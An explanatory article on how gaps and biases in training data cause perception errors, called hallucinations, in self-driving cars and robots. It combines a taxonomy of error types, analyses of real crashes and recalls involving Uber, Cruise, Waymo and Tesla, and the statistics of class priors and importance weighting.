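# How gaps and biases in training data cause hallucination in physical AI

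## What does it mean for a robot or a self-driving car to hallucinate?

Physical AI is artificial intelligence in a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot or a delivery drone. The machine's perception system turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead, moving left to right. To build this system, engineers train a neural network, a statistical model with millions of adjustable numbers, on a large collection of example images until its outputs match the answers that people have attached to those images. Sometimes the trained network gives a confident output that the scene does not support. Many researchers now call this a hallucination, a word best known from chatbots. Gaps and biases in the example images are one cause. Faulty sensors and badly designed software can produce failures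 that look similar, and much of the subject involves telling these causes apart.

### From sensor to brakes

At dusk, a self-driving car might approach a crossing without traffic lights as a cyclist, half hidden by a parked van, comes from the left. Cameras record the scene, and many cars also measure distance with lidar, which uses laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves. If a low sun dazzles the camera, or a knock twists it a few degrees on its mounting, every later stage of processing starts from a bad reading.

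The detector, a neural network, takes each camera frame and outputs a set of boxes, each with a class (such as "cyclist") and a confidence score. It may miss a cyclist, put a box around a shadow, or box the cyclist correctly but assign the class "pedestrian". A tracker then links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that a cyclist seen in two frames a tenth of a second apart counts as one object with a speed and a direction. If it links the cyclist's box to a van's, it outputs an object whose motion matches nothing in the street.

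A prediction module extends each track a few seconds into the future. It may forecast that the cyclist will stop at the kerb when she is about to ride on. The planner uses these forecasts to choose the car's path and speed, and it can choose badly even when every forecast is right, for instance by entering a gap that is too short. Finally, the controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, but a worn brake can prevent the car from carrying out even a good plan.

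On the podcast The Deep View in late 2024, Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, reduced this chain to perception, planning and actuation. She said most of the trouble arises in perception.

The detector's output depends on its training, and four terms describe that training and its limits. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as a box around a cyclist with the word "cyclist". The training distribution is the mix of situations in the training examples, including how often each occurs. If a company filmed mostly in California at midday, dusk in Oslo is almost absent from it. A scenario is a situation unfolding over time, including its place, conditions, participants and their actions. The van, the failing light and the cyclist's ride across the junction make up one scenario. The operating domain is the range of places and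 conditions for which the makers designed the machine. Problems are likely wherever the operating domain extends beyond the training distribution.

### The kinds of error

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort perception errors into six types, which affect the recognition of objects, their position or the timing of the information. They measured the effect of each type in one simulated setting. The car starts 250 metres from a junction without lights, where five vehicles with right of way cross its path at up to 54 km/h. Its control software looks for a gap in the traffic and adjusts the car's speed to meet it. In about half of 18,356 runs, the researchers altered the list of vehicles passed from perception to control, for example by deleting a vehicle.

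About one in a hundred runs without alterations ended in a collision. Taken together, the alterations tripled the collision rate and cut the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. The table lists the results alongside everyday examples of each error.

| Error | Everyday example | Type in Nascimento and colleagues | Collision odds against undisturbed runs | Closest approach reduced by |
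|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom object | A car brakes on an empty road for the shadow of a bridge | Phantom perception | 2.23 times | 1.60 m |
| Miss | A pedestrian in a dark coat gets no box | Missed detection | 5.20 times | 1.42 m |
| Miss across a whole area | Everything behind a patch of mud on the lens disappears | Blind region | 4.92 times | 1.85 m |
| Wrong class | A person on an electric scooter comes out as a pedestrian, with a forecast at walking pace | Included in phantom perception | No separate figure | No separate figure |
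| Wrong direction | A twisted camera shifts an oncoming car into the next lane | Angular drift | 2.52 times | 1.72 m |
| Wrong distance | A lorry 40 metres away comes out at 60 | Linear drift | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) | 1.52 m |
| Late recognition | A cyclist gets a box half a second after coming into view | Latency | 1.81 times | 1.11 m |

The ranking is specific to that junction. A camera error of 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by seven, while errors to the left made no significant difference, presumably because of the direction the traffic came from. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. The simulated perception also used the simulator's own record of vehicle positions, with some sensor error added, and the control software was deliberately simple. Nascimento and colleagues therefore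 treat the size of the effects as specific to their scenario and expect only the method and the list of types to carry over.

It makes sense that misses were the worst errors here, because a program that searches for gaps would treat the space occupied by an undetected vehicle as a gap. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, braking hard for a phantom could easily be more dangerous than a miss.

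### Three uses of one word

In computer vision, "hallucination" was once a favourable term for filling in plausible detail, for example to sharpen a blurred photograph of a face. The current uses are all unfavourable, but they differ in meaning.

Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, use "hallucination" to mean confident but irrelevant output on an out-of-distribution input, one of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data. A detector trained only on road vehicles hallucinates in this sense if it labels a camel as a car. They acknowledge that overconfidence also occurs on familiar inputs, but they study unfamiliar ones. Hallucinations are hard to count even under this definition. In widely used test sets that were supposed to contain only unfamiliar objects, they found that up to 13% of the objects belonged to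 familiar classes. A detector that correctly found a car in one of those images was therefore counted as hallucinating.

Nascimento and colleagues use "hallucination" for any distortion in the information that perception passes to control, whatever the cause. In their opening example, an insect landed on a car's rear camera, and the software built a surround view of the car with a giant fly in it. Training data did not cause that error. They take their definition from psychology, where a hallucination is an experience that has no matching stimulus but seems as real as a true perception. This definition fits phantoms well, but it fits misses badly because in a miss the stimulus is there and the system doesn't register it. It hardly fits late recognition at all.

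*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) applies the term to world models, which predict what a machine will observe next if it takes a given action, so that a planner can compare actions before trying any of them. Hansen and Wang call a prediction a hallucination when it is fluent and visually plausible but "decoupled from reality". This can happen even when the sensors work perfectly and the machine describes the present scene correctly, because the error is in the predicted future. They attribute these hallucinations mainly to gaps in data coverage, and they point out that an early error grows as later stages build on it, much as a bad camera reading does in the car at the crossing.

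Wu and colleagues define hallucination largely by its cause, Nascimento and colleagues by where it shows up, and Hansen and Wang by its plausible appearance. Ultralytics, a company that sells detection software, uses the term more narrowly in its glossary. It treats a car labelled as a truck as a classification error and reserves "hallucination" for the generation of false content.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), which takes most of its examples from language models, offers a way to make such disagreements explicit. It asks anyone who uses the word to specify the reference world against which to check the output, the inputs available to the model, and the rule that settles conflicts between sources. In the case of the fly on the lens, the giant fly is false if the reference is the street, but if the reference is the pixels, it is a fair account of what the camera recorded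 and the perception software made little error.

For questions about training data, the most workable definition of a hallucination is a confident output about the scene that the scene does not support, whether an invented object, a wrong identification or an unfounded prediction of what will happen next. This definition falls between the broad and narrow uses of the term. It treats an overlooked object as a miss, although some researchers count that as a hallucination too.

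### Cummings's comparison with chatbots

Cummings made the best-known case for describing cars and chatbots in the same terms in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). She had just served as senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. She argued that a language model guesses the next word from patterns in its training text, and that a driving system makes similar guesses about the road from images that people have labelled as car, pedestrian or tree. No collection of images can include every possibility, so nobody can list the failures in advance, and the system cannot assess whether its own estimate is good enough to act on. Her examples include sudden braking for a shadow, a robotaxi whose software forecast a turn that the oncoming car could not physically have made, and a fleet that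 moves to a city whose buses differ from those in its training data.

On The Deep View she went further, saying that all computer vision systems hallucinate and always will under current methods. But she also distinguished errors that more data would help with from errors that researchers have no idea how to stop, which complicates any account based on data alone. She is sure that the training sets don't include a man juggling in the middle of a San Francisco intersection. Engineers know that jugglers exist, though, and could in principle collect pictures of them in every pose, outfit and light; she suggested a million. Her example of the second kind was the errors caused by the rotating lights of police cars and fire engines. For these she proposed that the car pull over until the emergency vehicle has gone.

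The comparison between chatbots and self-driving cars works well for how they learn, since both extend patterns from past examples to new cases and can do so with misplaced confidence. It works less well for how they operate. A chatbot often has nothing to check its text against, while a car has the street and usually another sensor to compare with its camera. Abuelsamid (2024), in *Automated Driving Isn’t Magic and Shouldn’t Be Treated as Such*, calls the two kinds of network "conceptually similar (but not identical)", which seems about right.

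Phantom braking, her most striking example, is also weaker evidence than it looks. She calls its cause a mystery in the 2023 essay. Her later study of more than 200 robotaxi crashes in California, as reported in Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), attributed about half of them to the detection of nonexistent objects and only 10% to a failure to detect a real one. In nearly half of the crashes, another driver hit the robotaxi from behind. Such a collision may show that the robotaxi stopped abruptly, but not why, since an overcautious planner or a wrong forecast could cause the same kind of collision.

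Her emphasis has shifted slightly in Physics Today's *Q&A* (September 2026), where she talks about uncertainty and never uses the word "hallucination". She says neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", so a language model asked the same question twice gives two different answers. In her view, this helps with creative work but makes performance unpredictable elsewhere. She also describes driving several recent car models at an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour, a couple of hundred times in all. One driver-assistance system now on sale could not reliably detect the dummy, which is the opposite kind of failure from phantom braking.

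The remark about nondeterminism fits chatbots better than detectors. A chatbot usually draws each word at random from a set of likely ones, whereas a typical detector returns the same boxes for the same pixels. Its output varies on the road because the pixels change. Cummings put this better in a 2023 essay, noting that a car can behave very differently on the same stretch of road at different hours, possibly because of the angle of the sun.

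### What the word hides

The main objection to the term "hallucination" is that it covers sensor faults, classification errors and bad decisions, which need different fixes. The fly on the lens requires cleaning the lens or adding a second camera. The scooter rider misclassified as a pedestrian requires more scooter riders in the training data, or better labels on those already there. A car that enters too short a gap, despite placing every vehicle correctly, needs a different planner, which more street images will not provide. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark for language models, raises the same objection in its own field, where the term covers both misreading a fact and misremembering an earlier decision, even though these need different remedies.

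The output alone does not show what caused a hallucination. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, compares two driving models under camera failure. UniAD produced no detections, while ST-P3 produced what the thesis calls "noisy hallucinations". Someone who saw only ST-P3's output might well blame its training data, when in fact the camera had failed. Training on examples of camera failure might also have reduced the problem, so a remedy that uses data does not prove that data were the cause.

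Nascimento and colleagues use "hallucination" broadly, which is reasonable because they want to know whether a car stays safe when it misperceives the road. A tester can find that out without knowing what caused the error. But their usage is too broad for tracing a failure back to training data, which requires knowing the cause.

### Three faults in training data

Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the situations in a company's training data and those its machines encounter in use. If a fleet collects its images in sunny suburbs, they will show thousands of cyclists in daylight but hardly any in sleet, so a model trained on them will tend to be worse at detecting cyclists in sleet.

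Poor labels are wrong, missing or inconsistent answers on the training examples. If annotators don't draw boxes around half-hidden cyclists, training pushes the network towards treating them as background.

Training data has narrow scenarios when it covers too few different situations, however many hours of recording a company has. For example, ten thousand clips of cyclists riding straight across a junction don't show a cyclist who skids, falls and lies in the road.

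## Which accidents and recalls involved gaps in training data, and which only seem to?

No dataset contains everything that can happen on a road, so training data is easy to blame when a self-driving car crashes. Four questions help to test whether that blame is justified. What did the sensors register? How did the software describe the scene from those readings, and what did it forecast? What did the car then do? Would more or different training data have changed the description or the forecast?

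If the sensors registered nothing, the cause was probably the hardware or the weather. If the description and the forecast were right but the car still drove badly, the fault was in the planner. Training data are a possible cause only when the sensor readings were sound but the description or forecast was wrong. Even then, the cause could be a hand-written rule or an out-of-date map.

It is hard to know whether different training data would have helped in the cases below. The clearest evidence would be a rerun in which engineers feed the recorded sensor readings to two models that differ only in their training data, but none of the public documents on these cases contains one. Most of these documents are recall filings, which companies send to NHTSA when they find a safety defect. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall is usually a software update to cars that the company owns. The form has a field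 for the cause of the defect. In Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), that field contains only "NR", for "not reported", and in the five Waymo filings discussed below it contains either "NR" or nothing. None of the six filings describes the training data, so any claim that the data led to one of these recalls is an inference from the car's error and the company's remedy.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

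At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

The sensors worked. Radar picked the woman up 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and lidar did so 0.4 seconds later. The software then produced this series of labels and forecasts:

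| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
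| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The forecasts were poor because of how Uber's engineers had tied them to the labels. The software gave each class of object a typical goal, so it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It used an object's earlier positions to refine the forecast, but discarded them whenever the label changed. The woman's label kept changing, so the software kept discarding the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road.

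The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it had continuously labelled that person a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

The software placed the woman in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to step in. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, got no alert during that second. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. After the delay, the design still ruled out full braking because braking could reduce the force of the collision but no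 longer prevent it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A correct forecast less than a second and a half earlier would probably have saved her. By rough arithmetic, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from that speed within Uber's braking limits, and it was still about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle.

Different training data might have produced that forecast. Someone pushing a bicycle doesn't fit neatly into "pedestrian" or "bicyclist", and enough labelled examples of people doing so at night might have kept the system's label at "pedestrian". But Uber could have got a similar result without new data, by keeping an object's past positions when its label changed. Either change might have been enough, so it makes little sense to blame the crash on data alone or design alone.

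The NTSB's explanation of why the system mislabeled the woman is slightly inconsistent. In one passage, the investigators write that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design didn't account for jaywalkers. In their analysis, they write that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. That would explain why it predicted her path badly, but not why it mislabeled her. If the label did depend on her location, training on more pictures of people with bicycles would have helped little until engineers changed that dependence.

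Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, recording video as they went. Operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing midblock, and Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. The company therefore very probably had recordings of such crossings, but it is unknown whether anyone labelled them and used them for training.

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The software labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The original sensor data was therefore good enough to identify her. But the new software also kept past positions, combined the sensors differently and included other changes that Uber did not list. Those changes may have included a retrained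 classifier, or the new way of combining sensors may have been enough to stop the label from changing.

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the crash. Uber had switched it off, partly because Uber's radar and Volvo's would have interfered with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. These results suggest that software in an ordinary production car could handle the scene, although they probably overstate the system's performance because Volvo assumed ideal sensors.

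### Cruise and the articulated bus, 2023

On 23 March 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt (Hope, *GM’s Cruise Recalls Self-Driving Taxis, Updates Software After Crash*, 2023). A car with cameras, radar and lidar should easily detect a bus, and there are two different accounts of how the crash happened.

Cummings gave one account of the crash in her IEEE Spectrum essay. She wrote that Cruise blamed a model that estimated the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus, then rejected lidar data that had correctly detected it. On this account, the crash is a clear case of unrepresentative training data, much like that of a car trained in one country and driven in another where vehicles are larger or smaller.

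Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives the other account of why the car hit the bus. As the bus pulled out of a stop, the software detected its front and rear sections. The rear section then swung across and hid the front from the car's sensors. When the bus slowed down, the software kept predicting that the front section would move forward and pull the rear along, so the car braked too late. Cruise doesn't mention the dimensions of a normal bus or any rejected lidar data.

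In both accounts, the car in effect relied on a forecast that the bus would keep moving, even though its lidar presumably measured the back of the bus coming closer. The accounts are hard to reconcile on the shape of the bus, because software that had detected two linked sections was not treating it as an ordinary bus. The filing deserves more weight because Cruise had the car's records and was reporting to its regulator, whereas Cummings was summarising Cruise's explanation in a few lines.

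Two dates in the filing also count against a simple shortage of articulated buses in the training data as the cause. Cruise traced the fault to a software release on 12 January 2023, and a shortage of buses should have affected earlier versions too, unless that release contained a newly trained forecasting model. Cruise then updated all 300 affected vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash, which left very little time to collect and label data, retrain a model and test it, even for a company with plenty of stored recordings. The most likely cause is the logic for handling objects that drop out of sight.

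Cummings's example of a physically impossible forecast also involved a Cruise robotaxi. In June 2022 the car began a left turn across the path of an oncoming Prius, then braked hard and stopped halfway. The Prius drove straight on and hit it, injuring people in both cars. More recordings of oncoming traffic might have improved the forecast, but a check against basic physics would have rejected it without any new data.

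### A towed pickup, a utility pole and a person under a car

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's rearmost axle was turned sharply, so the pickup trailed at a constant slant across the centre turn lane and part of the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi came up from behind and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither robotaxi had passengers, and nobody was injured.

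Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the company's software to forecast the pickup's motion wrongly even though the sensors had a large vehicle in plain view. The error was also systematic, because two cars with the same software failed in the same way in the same unusual scene.

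Of all the cases here, this one looks most like the result of a narrow range of scenarios in the training data. A towed vehicle normally swings into line behind the truck, and a network trained on thousands of normal tows would tend to predict that this pickup was about to do the same. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, describes such a combination as exceptionally rare, so the training data probably contained few or no examples. However, a hand-written rule that vehicles travel the way they point could have caused the same error, because the pickup was moving backwards. Waymo began to install its fix nine days after the collisions and has not said whether it used new training data.

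Another Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024, while pulling over at low speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of the harm a collision with it would do. The map also lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

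The pole's low score may well have come from training data, since most utility poles stand behind a kerb and few cars ever have to treat one as an obstacle in the road. The missing road edge was also a data gap, but in the map rather than the training data. A correct map would have kept the car away from the pole regardless of the pole's score. Waymo changed both the software and the map for 672 vehicles.

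Training data are even less likely to contain a person lying under the car. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit and dragged a pedestrian whose feet and lower legs were visible to one of its side cameras throughout. According to a report quoted by The Autopian, the software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Training on pictures of people under cars might have helped it do both. But it would be far simpler to have the car stay where it is after hitting someone, which requires it to detect the impact but not to recognise a leg.

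### Tesla's phantom braking

Sudden braking for no visible reason is the best-known symptom of phantom objects, and Tesla's cars are the best-documented example. Their braking is harder to assess than any of the collisions above, because outsiders know what the cars did but not what the software detected.

NHTSA opened an inquiry in February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. By May it had 758, according to IEEE Spectrum. It closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a summary by its Office of Defects Investigation, lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and about 25,900 incidents in total, most of them reported by the manufacturer, among 695,000 cars. It lists no crashes or injuries.

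The agency said it closed the inquiry because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). According to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026), the agency also cited Tesla's software updates in early 2022 and a fall in reports from 300 at the start of the inquiry to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It said the braking had not pushed cars sideways out of position or narrowed the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision.

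All this concerns how dangerous the braking was, and the cause is still unclear. Reports may have fallen because Tesla retrained the detector on more shadows and bridges. Tesla could equally have raised the threshold for braking, so that the car ignored more phantom obstacles while the detector might still have produced as many. Some owners may also have grown used to the fault and stopped complaining.

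A higher threshold can also be dangerous, as the Tempe crash illustrates. Uber had introduced its one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake hard for no reason, but in Tempe the delay postponed braking for a real person. Uber removed the delay after the crash and told the NTSB that false alarms did not increase at test speeds of up to 25 mph.

Closing an inquiry also doesn't mean there was no defect. NHTSA said so when it closed a separate inquiry into Tesla's Smart Summon feature, Electrek reported. The agency has also stepped up an investigation into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software copes with reduced visibility. In that case, the sensors are the first thing to suspect. If glare completely washes out a camera image, training can't help the software see a pedestrian in it, although examples of glare might train the software to slow down.

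### Waymo in construction zones, 2026

Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's response to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

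Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is clearer about the April events than the May ones. In April the cars "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs, so those events were misses. If the signs were in plain view, it is reasonable to suspect that the training data included too few closed ramps. But the closures were planned in advance, so an up-to-date list of roadworks could have kept the cars away without their having to recognize any signs. Waymo's remedy includes a measure of this kind as well as new software.

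Waymo writes that in the May incidents its system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. If a car recognised the cones but gave more weight to another hazard, the fault was in its planning, and training on more pictures of cones would not have changed its choice. If it never recognised the zone, a gap in the training data is a plausible cause. The seven cars may not all have failed for the same reason.

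The remedy does not show which fault was to blame, because Waymo's new software both improves the recognition of construction zones and gives them a higher priority over other hazards. It also slows the car whenever it detects that it may be in such a zone, which helps with either fault. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

### A flooded road and stopped school buses

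Some failures happen in unusual scenes but have little to do with recognising them. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but drove on. Better flood detection would not have fixed this, because the car had already detected the water and its planner only slowed it down.

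Waymo attaches the word "potentially" to the warning, which leaves one doubt. If the software could not tell a deep flood from a large puddle, recordings of floods of known depth might have produced a firmer warning. But a cautious planner could stop whenever the water might be too deep, even without a firmer warning. While it worked on a final remedy, Waymo first barred its 3,791 affected vehicles from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, a response that used neither new recordings nor a new planner.

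The school bus recall is more complicated. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had wrongly determined that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off to clear the way.

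The software already contained the feature that keeps cars out of the way of buses. The premature starts appeared only after a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts the intentions of other road users. A prediction that the driver of a stationary school bus wants to get past would count as a hallucination in the sense used here, since nothing in the scene supports it. But the trigger was the software change, not a new kind of bus or street. If the new method was a newly trained network, its training data may have included too few stopped school buses, but the filing contains no evidence of this.

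Waymo's fix changed how its cars make decisions, so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. All 3,067 affected vehicles had the update by 17 November 2025. By then, the fault had led to 12 citations and no collisions.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had counted took place after November 2025, when the fix was supposedly complete. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six violations, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

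The violations continued after the update. The update may have failed in some situations, or the cars may also pass buses for a reason other than the wrong priority, such as failing to recognise a stop arm from certain angles or in poor light. Gaps in training data would be a much more likely cause of that kind of failure. The regulator is now investigating the causes.

### The cases side by side

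In the last column, "possibly" means that different training data could have produced the right output but that the evidence also fits another explanation.

| Case | Sensors | Software's output | What the car did | Would other training data have changed the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact | Changing labels, wrong forecasts | Braking held back by design | Possibly, but so would keeping her past positions |
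| Cruise, bus, 2023 | Detected both sections, then lost sight of the front | Bus still moving forward | Braked too late | Probably not |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Pickup in plain view | Wrong forecast of its motion | Two cars hit it | Probably |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Detected the pole | Low damage score | Hit it while pulling over | Possibly, but so would a correct map |
| Tesla, phantom braking, from 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Braked without visible cause | Unknown |
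| Waymo, closed ramps, April 2026 | Signs presumably in view | Signs not recognised | Entered construction zones | Possibly |
| Waymo, closed lanes, May 2026 | Cones presumably in view | Zone not recognised, or given too low a priority | Drove between the cones | Only if recognition failed |
| Waymo, flood, 2026 | Detected the water | Road possibly impassable | Slowed but drove on | No, the output was right |
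| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Detected the bus | Car wrongly judged to be in the way | Drove on too early | Possibly, but a software change set it off |

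## Why does a perception model answer confidently about something its data did not cover?

Two Waymo cars in Phoenix wrongly forecast the motion of the towed pickup, even though it was in plain view. A low confidence score would help in such a scene, because the planner could then slow down. Neural networks often output a high score instead, partly because of their training data and partly because of how engineers build and train them.

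### Training minimises an average

During training, the network processes an example, and a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from the label. The loss is close to zero if the network gives high confidence to the right answer, and large if it gives high confidence to a wrong one. An algorithm then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this over the whole dataset many times, which in effect minimises the average loss over the training examples. Unless engineers give it extra weight, a rare or dangerous example counts no more than any other.

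Suppose a detector makes errors on 2% of common scenes and 40% of rare ones, and rare scenes make up 1% of the training data. Its average error on that mix of scenes is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40% = 2.38%, which looks low. In a city where rare scenes make up 10% of driving, its average error would be 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 40% = 5.8%.

The rare scenes barely affect the average training error. Halving the error on them, from 40% to 20%, would lower the average by 0.2 percentage points, the same as reducing the error on common scenes from 2% to 1.8%. Where these two improvements compete for the network's capacity, training does not favor the rare scenes. In the city, the same halving would lower the average error by 2 points.

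A large network can often fit both kinds of scene, so competition between them is only part of the problem. The network might fit forty pictures of a rare vehicle perfectly and still fail on the same vehicle seen from behind.

### Training frequencies act as a prior

The class frequencies also affect the output for a single image. A classifier usually ends with a softmax step, which turns the raw class scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explain in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the usual training loss makes these numbers estimates of each class's probability given the image. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the evidence in the image and on the prior, which is how common each class was beforehand.

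Suppose a blurred figure at the roadside could be either a wheelchair user or a pedestrian, and the image is 20 times as likely if the figure is a wheelchair user. If wheelchair users made up 1% of the people in the training data, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by the evidence gives odds of 20 to 99, a probability of 17%, so an ideal network outputs "pedestrian" with 83% confidence. If wheelchair users made up 10%, the odds are 20 to 9 and the probability of a wheelchair user is 69%.

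The 17% is correct on a street where 1% of people use wheelchairs, but too low outside a hospital, where more people do. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) sets out a simple correction for cases where only the class frequencies differ between training and use. It depends only on the ratio of the two frequencies for each class. If wheelchair users make up 10% of people outside the hospital, engineers could multiply the wheelchair probability by 10 (10% over 1%) and the pedestrian probability by 0.91 (90% over 99%), then rescale so that the two add up to one. This raises the 17% to 69% without retraining, but engineers would need to know the local frequencies.

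The prior matters most when the evidence is weak. If fog reduces the evidence for the wheelchair from 20:1 to 2:1, the probability of a wheelchair falls to 2% and the network outputs "pedestrian" with 98% confidence. A worse image can therefore make an error more confident when the training sample is biased, although real networks only approximate this calculation.

### Weighting the examples

Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs differs between training and use, while the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, few training images may show sleet, but a cyclist in sleet should still be labeled a cyclist. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) lists selection bias and data collected for general use as common causes.

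The standard remedy is to multiply the loss on each training example x by an importance weight:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

Here p_use(x) is how often input x occurs in use, and p_train(x) is how often it occurs in the training data. In the city example, each rare scene gets a weight of 10% / 1% = 10, and each common scene gets a weight of 90% / 99%, or about 0.91. The weighted training error is then 0.99 × 0.91 × 2% + 0.01 × 10 × 40% = 5.8%, which matches the error rate in the city. Training with these weights therefore minimises the error in the city, even if every image came from somewhere else.

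Importance weighting works only if the training data include some of everything that occurs in use. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method works under this condition and fails without it. Each input x is weighted by p_use(x)/p_train(x), and multiplying this weight by p_train(x) gives p_use(x). The weighted training loss therefore equals the risk, which is the expected loss in use, wherever the training data cover the use. Where p_train(x) is zero, the weight would require dividing by zero. This problem is easy to overlook in practice because such inputs never appear in training, so the weighted loss leaves them out and is always smaller than the true risk. A company with no camels in its training data could reduce the weighted loss almost to zero while its cars failed at every camel.

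Fang and colleagues illustrate this with red and blue points in a grid of four squares. They train a classifier on the two left squares and test it on all four. Weighting works well with one arrangement of colours but fails completely with another. Their own method also uses a small set of examples from the place of use, here one point per square. It identifies which of these lie outside the training data and adds them to training directly. The remedy for a gap in the training data is therefore data from the missing region, although a small amount may help a lot.

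Weighting has practical problems even when data are sparse rather than missing. If a scene makes up one in 100,000 training images but one in 100 in use, its weight is 1,000. A single example can dominate the result, according to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), so one image with a badly drawn box could do a lot of damage. Engineers also have to estimate the weights, because nobody knows the true frequency of a camera image. Much of the theory assumes that the weights have an upper limit or are known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

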